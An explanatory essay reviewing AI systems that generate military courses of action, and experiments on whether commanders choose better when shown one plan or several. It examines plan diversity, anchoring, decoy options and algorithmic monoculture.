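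Suppose 8 of 100 tasks go to different agents in plan 1 than in plan 2. Reassigning a task changes two entries in the table of who does what, because one agent loses the task and another gains it, so the distance between the plans is √(2 × 8) = 4. If plan 3 differs from both on 50 tasks, it is √(2 × 50) = 10 away from each. The shortest links that connect all three plans have lengths of 4 and 10, for a total of 14. If plans 1 and 2 were identical, the total would fall to 10.

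An exact copy of a plan adds nothing to the score. But in a pool of 20 plans, a copy removes only one of 19 links, or about 5% of the total if the links are similar in length, so the program could still accept one in exchange for better compatibility. Poddar and colleagues want every plan to reach a threshold level of performance, but the sum includes no minimum quality requirement to enforce this.

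GenCOA then orders each agent's tasks using a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator, with penalties that rise steeply as more deadlines pass. In tests with 100 tasks, its orderings came within about 4% of an exact solver's on the number of tasks completed. The network took about a tenth of a second, while the solver averaged between 1 and 48 seconds depending on the number of agents. The genetic algorithm that allocates the tasks is far slower, taking about 25 minutes for 20 plans with two agents and up to 50 minutes with five. That is fast enough for planning the night before, but too slow for replanning in contact with an enemy.

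In that time, the algorithm achieved a modest gain in variety. With two agents, the finished pool was about 10% more diverse than the best of the random pools it started from. Random pools are hard to beat on this measure. Two random plans for two agents differ on about 50 of the 100 tasks. The most even split of 20 plans gives each task to one agent in ten plans and to the other in ten, so no pool can average more than about 53 differences per pair of plans. But two plans can differ on 50 scattered tasks without reflecting different ideas. If both send each agent all over the map, a commander might well see them as the same plan.

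Poddar and colleagues also tested what happens when conditions change. They slowed a random share of the routes between tasks by the same percentage. The top plan stayed first until 20% of the routes were 20% slower, when it dropped to second. They see this as a reason to keep a pool, but second out of 20 is still very good, so the result supports a single recommendation about as much. Their test with blocked routes is more persuasive. They counted a plan as invalid if it used a blocked route, and at least one of the 20 plans stayed valid with up to 5% of routes blocked. A commander with only one plan would have been much more likely to be left without a valid one.

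Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, also want staffs to consider more plans in the same planning time. They trained software on a version of StarCraft II to which they had added naval and undersea forces. Their approximation of the game runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. This speeds up the search for plans, but a designer still has to decide which of the resulting plans are different enough to show.

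### Asking a language model for distinct plans

Large language models can write plans without a long search or special training for each new scenario. *COA-GPT* (2024), by Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write a plan in seconds. The user supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of units, and the instructions to the model include short extracts from military doctrine. Each plan has a name, a summary of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit, either to attack a particular enemy or to move to a location and fight whatever it meets on the way. The user sees the plan as arrows on a map and can ask for changes in ordinary language.

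COA-GPT relies only on its instructions to the model to produce varied plans. These ask the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, and include the requirement that "each COA must differ significantly from the others". COA-GPT does not measure how much the plans differ, and a model can easily describe two plans as different while giving the units nearly the same orders.

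The published test didn't show whether the system could generate several plans at once, because each prompt asked for "a single military course of action". Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times in StarCraft II. In the scenario, a force has to cross a river by four bridges and take an objective on the far side. The force earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

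The text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that learned the scenario by trial and error, one of which needed 112,000 practice battles. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of an expert player's average score, but it lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave orders only once, at the start, while the others could adjust theirs throughout the battle.

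The game is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation in the scores came from differences between the plans. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore produces some variety, but nobody measured whether the plans differed in ways a commander would care about. Goecks and Waytowich suggest showing commanders several options as future work.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that focuses on testing plans. It uses several language-model agents. One proposes a few routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and a third builds the plan with the highest overall value. A rule-based checker sends back any plan that breaks a physical or resource limit. The system then tests candidate plans against a simulated opponent that predicts where the attacking aircraft will go. It ranks the plans for the commander by a single score,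 which rises with success and falls with losses, ammunition use and deviation from the planned path, but does not reward a plan for differing from the others.

The plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model tested. But the success rate depends heavily on the opponent. Plans from another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded 67% of the time on the easier setting against an opponent run by the language model GLM-5, and only 4% of the time against the specially trained opponent. The 67% probably comes from very few battles, since every figure reported for GLM-5 is a multiple of one third. Even so, a minimum success rate of 50% could accept all of these plans or none, depending on which opponent the designer chose.

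### How many candidates are worth showing?

COA-Bench is a test bed for comparing ways of generating plans. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), published in September. It represents a plan as a chain of actions with an objective, a force and sometimes a branch, such as scouting first and then either striking or withdrawing. The basic quality score is:

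> Quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

In the main experiment, the friendly side (blue) had one fixed plan in each of 50 artificial scenarios. The enemy side (red) responded with either one random plan or the highest-quality plan of eight. Blue won 92% of the simulated battles against the single random plan and 82% against the best of eight. A plan can therefore look stronger than it is when the software tries too few enemy responses.

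A random sampler generated the eight red candidates, which were enemy responses, without using a language model. On average, 2.16 of the eight were Pareto-optimal. This figure therefore doesn't measure how many good plans AI planners produce.

The number is also close to what chance would produce. If eight plans were scored at random on two unrelated criteria, an average of about 2.7 would be Pareto-optimal (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to 1/8). That average is lower if the criteria tend to rise and fall together, and usually higher if there are more of them. The figure still shows that a designer who wants to offer several Pareto-optimal plans should generate many more plans than they intend to offer. Discarding the other six could be a mistake, though, if the scores leave out something important, as with the river crossing that avoids the northern bridge.

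Vidra and colleagues conclude that several plans are more useful than one when they are diverse. They didn't test this on people, and their more elaborate planner outputs only one plan. Five agents each propose a blue plan from a different point of view: manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber, supply and protection. Other agents look for the enemy's best reply to each plan, the program revises the two strongest, and an adjudicator selects one. Difference from the other candidates makes up 10% of a plan's basic score. A commander might learn more from seeing the supply agent's plan beside the manoeuvre agent's than from seeing only the winner.

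### Systems that end with one plan

Other designs also generate many plans and then narrow them down to one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes such a system for the South Korean military. The AI would read the higher headquarters' order, build a picture of the terrain and enemy, and generate a range of feasible plans. The system would then simulate each plan against the enemy's most likely plan, compare the results on success, damage and reliability, and recommend the best.

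The commander would see the predicted outcome of each plan, with an explanation of where its advantages and disadvantages arose, and would make the final decision. But the design has no diversity measure, so the other plans could easily be near-copies of the recommended one. It also tests plans against only the most likely enemy plan, a step back from Fox, which used six enemy plans.

Any real planning system has to leave out most possible plans, and its search method determines which ones. Fox's simplified description of a single attack allowed 45 billion plans, and the Swedish problem allows far more. Park and colleagues write that current AI is advanced enough to generate "all possible CoA options" once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but this can't be literally true.

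#### Are the alternatives as safe as the recommendation?

CONCORD, a planner for air strikes, provides evidence on a risk of adding alternatives to a recommendation. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues trained several programs to choose plans that would rarely break three limits. At least 90% of crewed aircraft had to survive, which in practice meant all of them, because each scenario had only four or six. Surviving aircraft had to keep a fuel reserve, and no aircraft could enter closed airspace. Each plan consists of six choices, including the routes, the weapons and whether to attack the air defences first.

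Each trained program gives every possible plan a probability. It recommends the most probable plan, and drawing at random from the rest of the distribution is a simple way to get alternatives. Bagci and colleagues tested both kinds of plan on 3,000 simulated missions per training method. With PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, the recommended plans broke a limit in 12 missions and the randomly drawn ones in 174. With FOCOPS, another method, the counts were 12 and 87. Part of the gap arose because the programs hadn't finished learning and still gave some probability to bad plans. Longer training might shrink it, but a commander comparing three options couldn't tell that the second and third were much riskier.

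In Bagci and colleagues' own method, HardNet-PPO, a separate model predicts each plan's risk, and the program can choose only from plans whose predicted risk is below a limit. Its recommended plans broke a limit in 16 missions and its randomly drawn plans in 19. In two of the five scenarios, the added safety made the plans less effective. The program was trained three times, giving six results for those two scenarios. In four of the six, it recommended not flying at all, and in another the aircraft flew safely but destroyed nothing. Other training runs showed that a safe and effective plan existed in both scenarios.

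A recommendation to stand down can mean that no safe plan exists or only that the program hasn't found one. Bagci and colleagues want such tools to show commanders which is the case, but this is hard because the software would need information about plans it never found.

Plans in CONCORD can also differ in ways that don't matter. Of its 8,640 possible plans, 2,304 keep the strike aircraft on the ground. Two of these can differ in five of their six choices, including routes and weapons that nobody will use. A diversity measure that counted differing choices would rate them as very different.

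### Who has tried these systems?

Almost all the published evidence comes from simulations:

| System | Test setting | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | One type of brigade attack | Early demonstrations to military users |
| Swedish method | One enemy advance, with 1 to 16 friendly platoons | None |
| GenCOA | 100 tasks in fixed places, with two to five agents | None |
| COA-GPT | One river crossing in StarCraft II | One expert player, plus scripted comments on the plans |
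| IFPV | One type of air attack at two levels of difficulty | None |
| COA-Bench | 50 artificial scenarios | None |
| CONCORD | Five air strikes in the wargame *Command: Modern Operations* | None |
| Park and colleagues' design | Not built | None |

Human input in the COA-GPT test was limited to two comments, which Goecks and Waytowich gave on every plan to keep the comparison fair. The first was to have friendly aircraft attack enemy aircraft, and the second was to send a scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Scores rose and varied less after these comments, though less variation would be expected when every plan receives the same corrections. The test shows that the model can follow good advice, but not that commanders would give such advice or choose well among several plans.

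People have tried some related tools, including Weasel (a later planning program from Hayes's group), CADET, and the software in recent US Air Force trials. In 1998, Hayes and Schlabach had evidence about Fox only from the demonstrations, and they had scheduled a detailed user evaluation for that summer. They had expected the interface to matter, but were surprised by how much users' acceptance of Fox depended on it, including how the program presented its results and how much control it gave users over the inputs and the final choice.

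## Do people choose better when shown several plans?

In two small experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, people did better when shown several machine-made plans than when shown one. Neither experiment closely resembled a real command decision, and neither established whether the plans have to differ in substance. Other kinds of study provide a little evidence on that question, including tests on Army officers around 1990 and a recent trial in which volunteers fought imaginary forest fires.

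### The Air Force experiments

Both experiments used much the same game. A series of tasks with no backstory appeared on a screen, and participants sent one of eight vehicles, labelled A to H, to each task. The researchers treated each choice of vehicle as a course of action. Each vehicle had four numbers: the points it would earn, the minutes it would take, the fuel it would burn and the chance that the enemy would detect it. Participants tried to score as many points as they could before time ran out. A chart with one axis for each number and one coloured line for each vehicle showed the trade-offs.

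Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of the chart:

- the vehicle with the most points
- the four vehicles with the most points
- four vehicles chosen for variety: the one with the most points, the quickest, the one that used the least fuel and the one least likely to be detected
- all eight vehicles

The single-plan chart was significantly less effective than the other three, both on objective measures and in participants' opinion. None of those three stood out as the best.

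However, the program chose the single plan on points alone, and in a game like this the plan with the most points can easily be a bad one. Suppose vehicle A offers 25 points, takes 16 minutes and has a 50% chance of detection, which would forfeit the points. Vehicle B offers 10 points, takes 5 minutes and has a 17% chance of detection. On average, A earns 12.5 points, or 0.78 a minute, and B earns 8.3 points, or 1.66 a minute. B is about twice as good when time is the limit, but the single-plan chart would show A. People may have done badly with that chart because the recommendation was poor, rather than because they saw only one.

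The laboratory's second experiment, also published in 2019, used better advisers. Twelve employees of an Air Force base, aged 19 to 51, worked with two software agents that ranked the vehicles. Agent A weighed all four numbers, while Agent B ignored the chance of detection, as the participants knew. The chart showed the agent's top plan, its top four or all eight. Participants had 30 seconds for each choice and lost 25 of the trial's 480 simulated minutes if they ran out of time. Each person made roughly 175 choices across the main trials.

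| Measure | Significant differences between the charts |
|---|---|
| Score | With Agent B, lower with one plan than with four (d = 1.35) |
| Detections by the enemy | With Agent A, more with eight plans than with one (d = 1.69) or four (d = 1.13) |
| Response time | Fastest with four plans, about three seconds slower with eight, slowest with one |
| Workload, as rated by participants | Higher with one plan than with four (d = 1.06) or eight (d = 1.21) |
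| Looking up hidden details | With Agent A, more often with one plan than with four (d = 1.46) or eight (d = 2.23) |

Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

The scores fit the argument for showing several plans quite well. Extra plans raised the score when the agent had overlooked something the participant could see. When the agent took everything into account, the researchers found no significant gain from showing four plans instead of one, although with 12 participants they could easily have missed a moderate one. They concluded that several plans were better whichever agent people had. The results for speed and workload support that conclusion, but the scores support it only for Agent B.

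People took longest with the single-plan chart because they repeatedly moved the mouse over the screen to call up the numbers for other vehicles. Their slow responses show that a single recommendation saves no time if people look up the alternatives anyway. However, they could always look up all eight plans this way, so the experiment tested how much to display at once. A commander who receives one plan from planning software may have nothing else to look up.

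Participants' choices matched the agent's recommendation only 35% of the time on average, though that is nearly three times the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among eight vehicles. The researchers saw the 35% rate as a sign of low trust, and several participants said they trusted neither agent. As the researchers warned, agreement doesn't measure reliance, because a person who ignored the agent and weighed the same numbers would often pick the same vehicle. Agreement was higher when Agent A's plan appeared alone than with any of Agent B's charts. The researchers suspect that people running out of time clicked on the recommended vehicle to avoid the penalty.

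In this second experiment, a line of text below every chart named the agent's preferred plan, even when the chart showed four or eight plans. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the software shows several plans and recommends none. The first experiment seems to have done so, but it compared the larger sets with a single plan chosen on points alone.

#### Four plans or eight?

Participants were split between four and eight plans. Seven of the 12 preferred four, which they found less cluttered, and four preferred eight, which gave them the whole picture. The last wanted four from Agent A and eight from Agent B. In extra trials with no time limit, participants could switch between the charts, and they chose the single plan only once. They picked four plans more often with Agent A and eight more often with Agent B. This was sensible, since they knew that Agent B had a blind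 spot, but users of real planning software will seldom know where its blind spots are.

The one clear drawback of showing eight plans was a higher number of detections with Agent A. The researchers attribute this to clutter. They also suggest that knowing about Agent B's weakness made people watch the detection figures more closely when they worked with that agent.

Research on consumer-style choice offers a rough comparison. In the experiment in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people were more satisfied choosing from 12 options than from 4 or 24, but felt more confused as the number of options grew. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether someone chose well, and a course of action takes far longer to understand than most items on a list.

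The two Air Force experiments also differ from planning in a headquarters. Each plan consisted of four numbers, all of them accurate. Participants could see even Agent B's blind spot, the chance of detection, on the screen. When planning software leaves out the state of a riverbank, the display usually omits it too, so the commander has to learn about it elsewhere. The researchers add that a single plan might have done better under more severe time pressure, or if participants had been doing other jobs at the same time.

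### Do the plans have to be different?

Two of Behymer and colleagues' charts offer the most interesting comparison for anyone designing an option set. One showed the four vehicles with the most points, and the other showed four chosen for variety. Neither was clearly better.

This is weak evidence against variety, because the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit. The researchers balanced the eight vehicles so that none was clearly the best. The four with the most points could therefore still differ widely in time, fuel and risk, whereas a planning program's top four plans are more likely to be versions of the same attack. Participants could also take as long as they liked to look up the vehicles that the chart left out, which would have shrunk any difference in results between the two sets. The second experiment did not include the varied set.

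In contrast, Brill and colleagues reported in 1990 that people did better with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones. The similar set resembled the results of a sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes a model's inputs slightly and solves it again. This comparison is much closer to the problem of near-copies than a choice among four vehicles with unrelated numbers. But Brill and colleagues had spent a decade developing and promoting a method for producing different alternatives, so an independent repeat on military plans would be very useful.

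Both results could be right, since distinct plans may be better than near-copies while making an already mixed set more varied may add little. Testing this would take at least three groups of officers working on the same missions. One group would see a single plan, one would see three near-copies of it, and one would see three distinct plans. In some missions, the top plan would have a flaw that officers could find but the software couldn't.

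Such a test would need to be bigger than the Air Force ones. Suppose officers end up with a sound plan 60% of the time with a single recommendation and 75% of the time with distinct plans. By a standard calculation, the test would need about 150 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that always recommended a first plan and a second one. The experiment varied how much the agent revealed about its reasoning but not the number of plans, so it can't show whether the second plan helped.

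### Listing what the enemy might do

Weasel, from the group that built Fox, helps intelligence analysts list possible enemy courses of action. A staff can use these to test its own plans. The user enters assumptions, such as how far the enemy has advanced and whether it will defend every approach, and Weasel generates every arrangement of enemy units that fits them. The user can change the assumptions and run it again, or drag units to new positions.

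Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, tested it on nine Air Force and nine Army members with between 1 and 21 years of service. They classed the five with at least six years' experience as experts and the other 13 as intermediates. Everyone worked through three scenarios, using a different method for each:

- **Choose:** The user listed enemy plans by hand, then saw Weasel's list and picked one list or the other.
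- **Revise:** The user listed enemy plans by hand, then saw Weasel's list and could borrow from it.
- **Start from Weasel:** The user saw Weasel's list first, then wrote their own.

Two evaluators with Army experience scored every list from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely. Lists made with Weasel's help scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.018). The intermediates improved greatly (p = 0.0002), and their scores no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts did not improve significantly (p = 0.251), but there were only five of them, so the test could have detected only a large gain.

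#### A list with a hole in it

For the third scenario, Hayes and colleagues deliberately used a case that Weasel handled badly. Weasel listed four enemy plans but left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. The average quality of users' lists still rose slightly, though the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

Five users nevertheless left out the same plans as Weasel, while only one person had done so working by hand. (One passage gives the number as three out of 18, but the breakdown covers five.) Three of the experiment's five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 intermediates. The groups are too small to show that experts were more at risk, but experience didn't reliably protect them.

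Earlier research with the flight-planning software had suggested that people are less likely to adopt a computer's mistake if they explore the problem themselves first. Hayes and colleagues found no such effect, because four of the five had made their own lists before they saw Weasel's. But their experiment is too small to show whether working alone first helps. Two of the three methods started with work by hand, so three or four of the five would be expected to have worked that way if the order made no difference. One of those two methods also forced users to take one complete list or the other, so anyone who preferred Weasel's had to accept the gap in it.

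Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of solutions may be less dangerous than a single risky one, such as the route between two storms that some of the pilots accepted. One reason is that an incomplete list is easier to repair. The four enemy plans on Weasel's list were still worth preparing for, so the user only had to add to them. Someone with a single risky plan has to reject it and find another. A risky plan can also fail as soon as someone carries it out, while a missing enemy plan does harm only if the enemy chooses it or something like it.

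The same reasoning applies to a commander's own options. If the software leaves out the southern attack but shows a sound one from the north and another from the centre, the commander loses an option but may still win. But gaps are hard to notice. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, a lesson about bias reduced how many wrong instructions students obeyed but not how many events they missed. If the enemy does defend every approach, a staff that tested its attack only against the four plans on Weasel's list may be unprepared.

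### Officers who tried out more plans

More plans can also make people more confident in a bad idea. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (1996), Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues tested planning aids for the US Army on 56 serving officers, from warrant officers to lieutenant colonels. Some worked alone as the division's operations officer, while others worked in pairs, with the second person as the intelligence officer.

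Each individual or pair planned the next move for an American mechanised division at about 86% strength with orders to attack. According to the opening briefing, a fresh enemy force, the 14th Tank Army, would probably go elsewhere, but an officer could work out from the intelligence reports that it was heading straight for the division. Leddo and colleagues judged that the right decision was to defend both routes into the division's area. The Army had no official solution to the exercise, but their view seems reasonable given the size of the approaching force.

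Half the individuals and half the pairs could use two aids. One organised the intelligence reports, and the other was a wargaming program on a desktop computer. Officers gave the program a plan and a set of enemy units, and it forecast the losses and the movement of the front line. Officers had to devise the plans themselves, but the program made it easy to try several.

Those who used the aids considered 4.3 plans on average, compared with 1.8 for those without them. Part of this increase was built in, because the researchers counted every plan that officers ran through the wargame. The aids also seem to have helped people understand the situation. Nine of the 13 individuals and pairs who used them found the tank army, compared with six of the 18 who had no aids. Their choices were another matter:

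| | Chose to defend without aids | Chose to defend after using the aids |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Pairs | 7 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

Every pair that used the aids attacked, including six pairs that had found the tank army. Leddo and colleagues left out four individuals and one pair who had declined to use the aids, which could distort the comparison. If that pair is included, one of nine pairs did not attack, still far below seven of nine in the comparison group. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, so the difference probably wasn't due to chance.

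The researchers noticed that many pairs removed some enemy units from the wargame, arguing that those units wouldn't join the fight, and then chose a plan that the program showed to be successful. None of the officers who had missed the tank army ever ran a wargame that included it. They compared more plans than the unaided officers did, but they tested those plans only against the enemy force they hoped to face.

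An earlier, smaller study in the same project had much better results. The researchers supplied the forecasts themselves, based on the enemy force actually present. Ten of the 15 people with forecasts changed their minds at least once in two scenarios. In the scenario without the tank army, the best choice was to attack in the north. One of the five people without forecasts chose it, compared with three of the five who saw only the odds of success and the expected casualties, and all ten who also saw the relative strength of the two sides.

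Both studies encouraged people to look at several plans, but only the later one let them choose what the plans would be tested against. Leddo and colleagues recommend that software challenge its users' best-case assumptions, for example by asking when an assumption might be false and how that would affect the decision. A planning program could also test every plan against an enemy move the user considers unlikely, and show the result whether or not anyone asks for it.

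### Larger trials outside the military

Machine-learning researchers have run much larger trials of a related design, in which software narrows a question down to a set of possible answers and a person picks one. They usually build the sets with conformal prediction, a method that makes the set larger when the model is less certain. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Collect questions with known answers and run the model on them.
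2. For each question, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Find the threshold that a chosen share of these results, such as 90%, do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of questions.
4. For a new question, work out the same number for every possible answer, and show the answers that fall below the threshold.

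Suppose there are 99 known questions and the 90th-smallest result is 0.7. The software shows any answer to which the model gives a probability above 0.3. If the model gives one answer 0.9, the software shows only that answer. If the model gives two answers 0.45 and 0.35, the software shows both. Over many questions, the right answer will be among those shown at least 90% of the time, as long as the new questions are of the same kind as the known ones.

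*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets on 450 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of help so that each contained the right answer about equally often.

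People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with no help on all three tasks, with large effects (d = 0.8 to 1.0). They were also more accurate than people who always saw three answers, by a smaller margin (d = 0.4 to 0.7). The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length indicated the model's confidence. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

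These sets helped most when they contained only one answer, so much of the benefit came from not showing alternatives when the model was confident. Planning software could likewise show one plan when it scores far above the rest and three when the scores are close. This would work only if the software's confidence were a reliable guide to plan quality, and a brittle program can assign high confidence to an unworkable plan, such as one that crosses a flooded ford.

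Cresswell and colleagues had no group that always saw a single answer, so their trial can't show that several suggestions are better than one. They say an earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller made this comparison, but object that its images were chosen partly to highlight cases where the model's top answer was wrong. In their own trial, the model alone did better than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where the model was right 67% of the time and people were right 59% of the time.

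#### Should people be free to leave the list?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked whether people should have to choose from the set. In their study, 2,751 people made 194,407 judgements about what was in a picture. They were more accurate when the software made them choose from the set than when it also let them give another answer. Evidently, when people went outside the set, they were wrong more often than they would have been inside it.

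It would be a mistake to apply this result to commanders, because it depends on sets that nearly always contain the right answer. The researchers could arrange this because they had plenty of pictures with known labels, but nobody has a comparable stock of battles with known best plans. When the right answer is missing, a strict system also guarantees a mistake by someone who might have got it right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this kind of harm. It also found that when the right answer was included, people did better with smaller sets, except when the task was too easy for the size to matter.

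People shown a set of possible answers must also decide how to use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to do so is "underdefined". Someone who sees three answers knows that all three are plausible but not which is most likely. A commander with three plans has a similar problem, but a harder one, because more than one plan may work.

#### Putting out fires

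The trial closest to planning used a forest-fire game, because each move affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play it ten times each. The forest is a grid of 100 squares. On every turn the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may spread from the others.

A trained AI program rates every burning square as a possible move, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then lets the player choose only among the best moves:

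> Allowed moves = all moves with a rating of at least (the best rating − ε)

The value of ε sets a minimum quality for the moves the player can choose. When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning square. When it is close to 0, there is usually only one move to choose, so the program is in effect playing by itself. The software also gives the lower-ranked moves a small random boost, which helps the researchers find the best value of ε.

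Players did best when ε was around 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people who could choose any square and 2.31% better than the program alone. The score is roughly a count of the squares that catch fire, so the 2.31% gain amounts to at most about two squares out of 100. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of values of ε and reported the gain for the best one, which probably overstates the gain slightly. But when they pooled the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the advantage over the program was still statistically significant (p = 0.01).

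This is better evidence for a short list over a single recommendation than anything in the military experiments, at least in terms of numbers. The program played the game far better than people did on their own, but people choosing among its best moves did slightly better than the program alone. Perhaps this is because the program's ranking is least informative when two moves have nearly the same rating, so a person's judgement can help there and can't do much harm.

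Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and say the result may not carry over to real tasks. Players who were offered only one move had to take it, whereas a commander can refuse a plan. The software also didn't try to offer distinct moves, so two of the choices might be neighbouring squares on the same edge of the fire. The trial supports giving people a few options that meet a fairly strict quality standard, but it didn't test whether those options should be distinct.

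## Can a list of plans still steer the commander?

A list of plans can still steer a commander. The software may mark a favourite, pad the list with weak plans, build every plan on the same mistake or leave the best plan out. Designers have proposed several displays to counter this, but researchers have tested them mostly on doctors, emergency responders and online volunteers, and rarely on officers choosing between plans of attack.

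### Marking a favourite

If the software puts a star beside plan B, the commander may read plan B first and judge the others by how they differ from it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where early information pulls later judgements towards it. A commander in a hurry may read only the starred plan, and the list then has the same effect as a single recommendation.

Time pressure seems to make anchoring worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's risk prediction at the start of a task. When the prediction was wrong, people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it.

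A list of plans isn't neutral just because none is marked as recommended, since one plan still has to come first. *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, by Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, presents a display for planning a robot's route. The user mixes three goals (speed, stealth and safety), and the program highlights the route that best fits the mixture. Before the user touches anything, it already highlights the route that weights all three goals equally. That route is effectively a recommendation, because the user hasn't said that the goals matter equally.

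People can also start with a favourite. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, propose that people answering general-knowledge questions pick the most familiar option, search their memory for reasons it is true and neglect the other option, which makes them overconfident. A commander who has always attacked at dawn could likewise look for reasons to choose a dawn attack and neglect the other plans, even if the list recommends no plan.

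Hiding the ranking also withholds information. In Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff had limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They made more correct decisions with a display that summarised the patient's data and gave a recommendation than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But the two displays didn't differ significantly from each other, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement. The recommendation also appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already made an initial decision, so they often used it to check that decision.

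Planning software could copy that timing by showing the plans in random order without scores, then revealing its ranking once the commander has made a provisional choice. No published experiment seems to have compared a marked set of military plans with the same set unmarked.

### Plans included to lose

Human staffs do write the throwaway plans that the Army's handbook warns against. Brender (2025), a retired US Army major who has taught the planning process, says in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs are used to producing "a directed COA (with two throwaways)". The directed COA, or course of action, is the plan the commander wanted.

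A weak plan can do more than fill a space. Suppose a commander sees these three:

| Plan | Hours to take the town | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 45 |
| C | 13 | 35 |

Choosing between A and B means trading speed against casualties. C is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should pick it. But C has fewer casualties than B, so B isn't clearly better than C. Psychologists call an option like C a decoy, because adding it to the list can make A look better even though nothing about A or B has changed.

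Software can fill a list with weak plans by accident, even when nobody is protecting a favourite, if it doesn't apply a strict minimum standard of quality. This happened with the Swedish program, where most of the options displayed were losing ones.

Limiting the list to the Pareto front removes C, because A beats it on everything the model measures. The front can also exclude a plan whose advantage the model doesn't measure, so the software could keep rejected plans off the main list but let the commander look them up.

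Brender's solution is to use the two plans the commander doesn't choose as fallbacks for the same mission, or as deception plans, which the enemy will find believable because they could have worked. To produce plans of that standard, the staff lists the main risks and finds more than one way to counter each. For example, one plan could use artillery to suppress the enemy's air defences, while another could use a deception to draw their attention elsewhere. The staff then compares how much each plan reduces the risks. One might give 60 minutes without enemy fire, for instance, and another 30.

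Brender reports no test of this method, and it leaves out anything planners can't count, including public sentiment and the enemy's resolve. But a commander can still use the underlying idea to check a machine-made list quickly, by asking whether the staff would be willing to keep each plan as a fallback.

### One model behind every plan

Extra plans help little if they all fail together, as the river-crossing calculation showed. Plans from one program are not independent opinions, because they share its map, its casualty tables and its assumptions about the enemy. If all three plans use the northern bridge, the staff may still take the agreement as confirmation that the bridge is safe. Something similar happens in groupthink, when members of a close group stop voicing doubts because everyone else seems to agree.

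The problem grows when many headquarters use the same software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A shared scoring rule makes their mistakes happen together. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that such a rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

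Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) apply the idea to armies in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, arguing that common AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. Their argument is based on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, not on an experiment, but the danger is plausible. An enemy who discovers what one program misses could exploit it against every headquarters that relies on the program.

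Planners could draw plans from several models, but how much this would help depends on whether the models make different mistakes. The evidence on that is harder to interpret than it first appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as possible causes.

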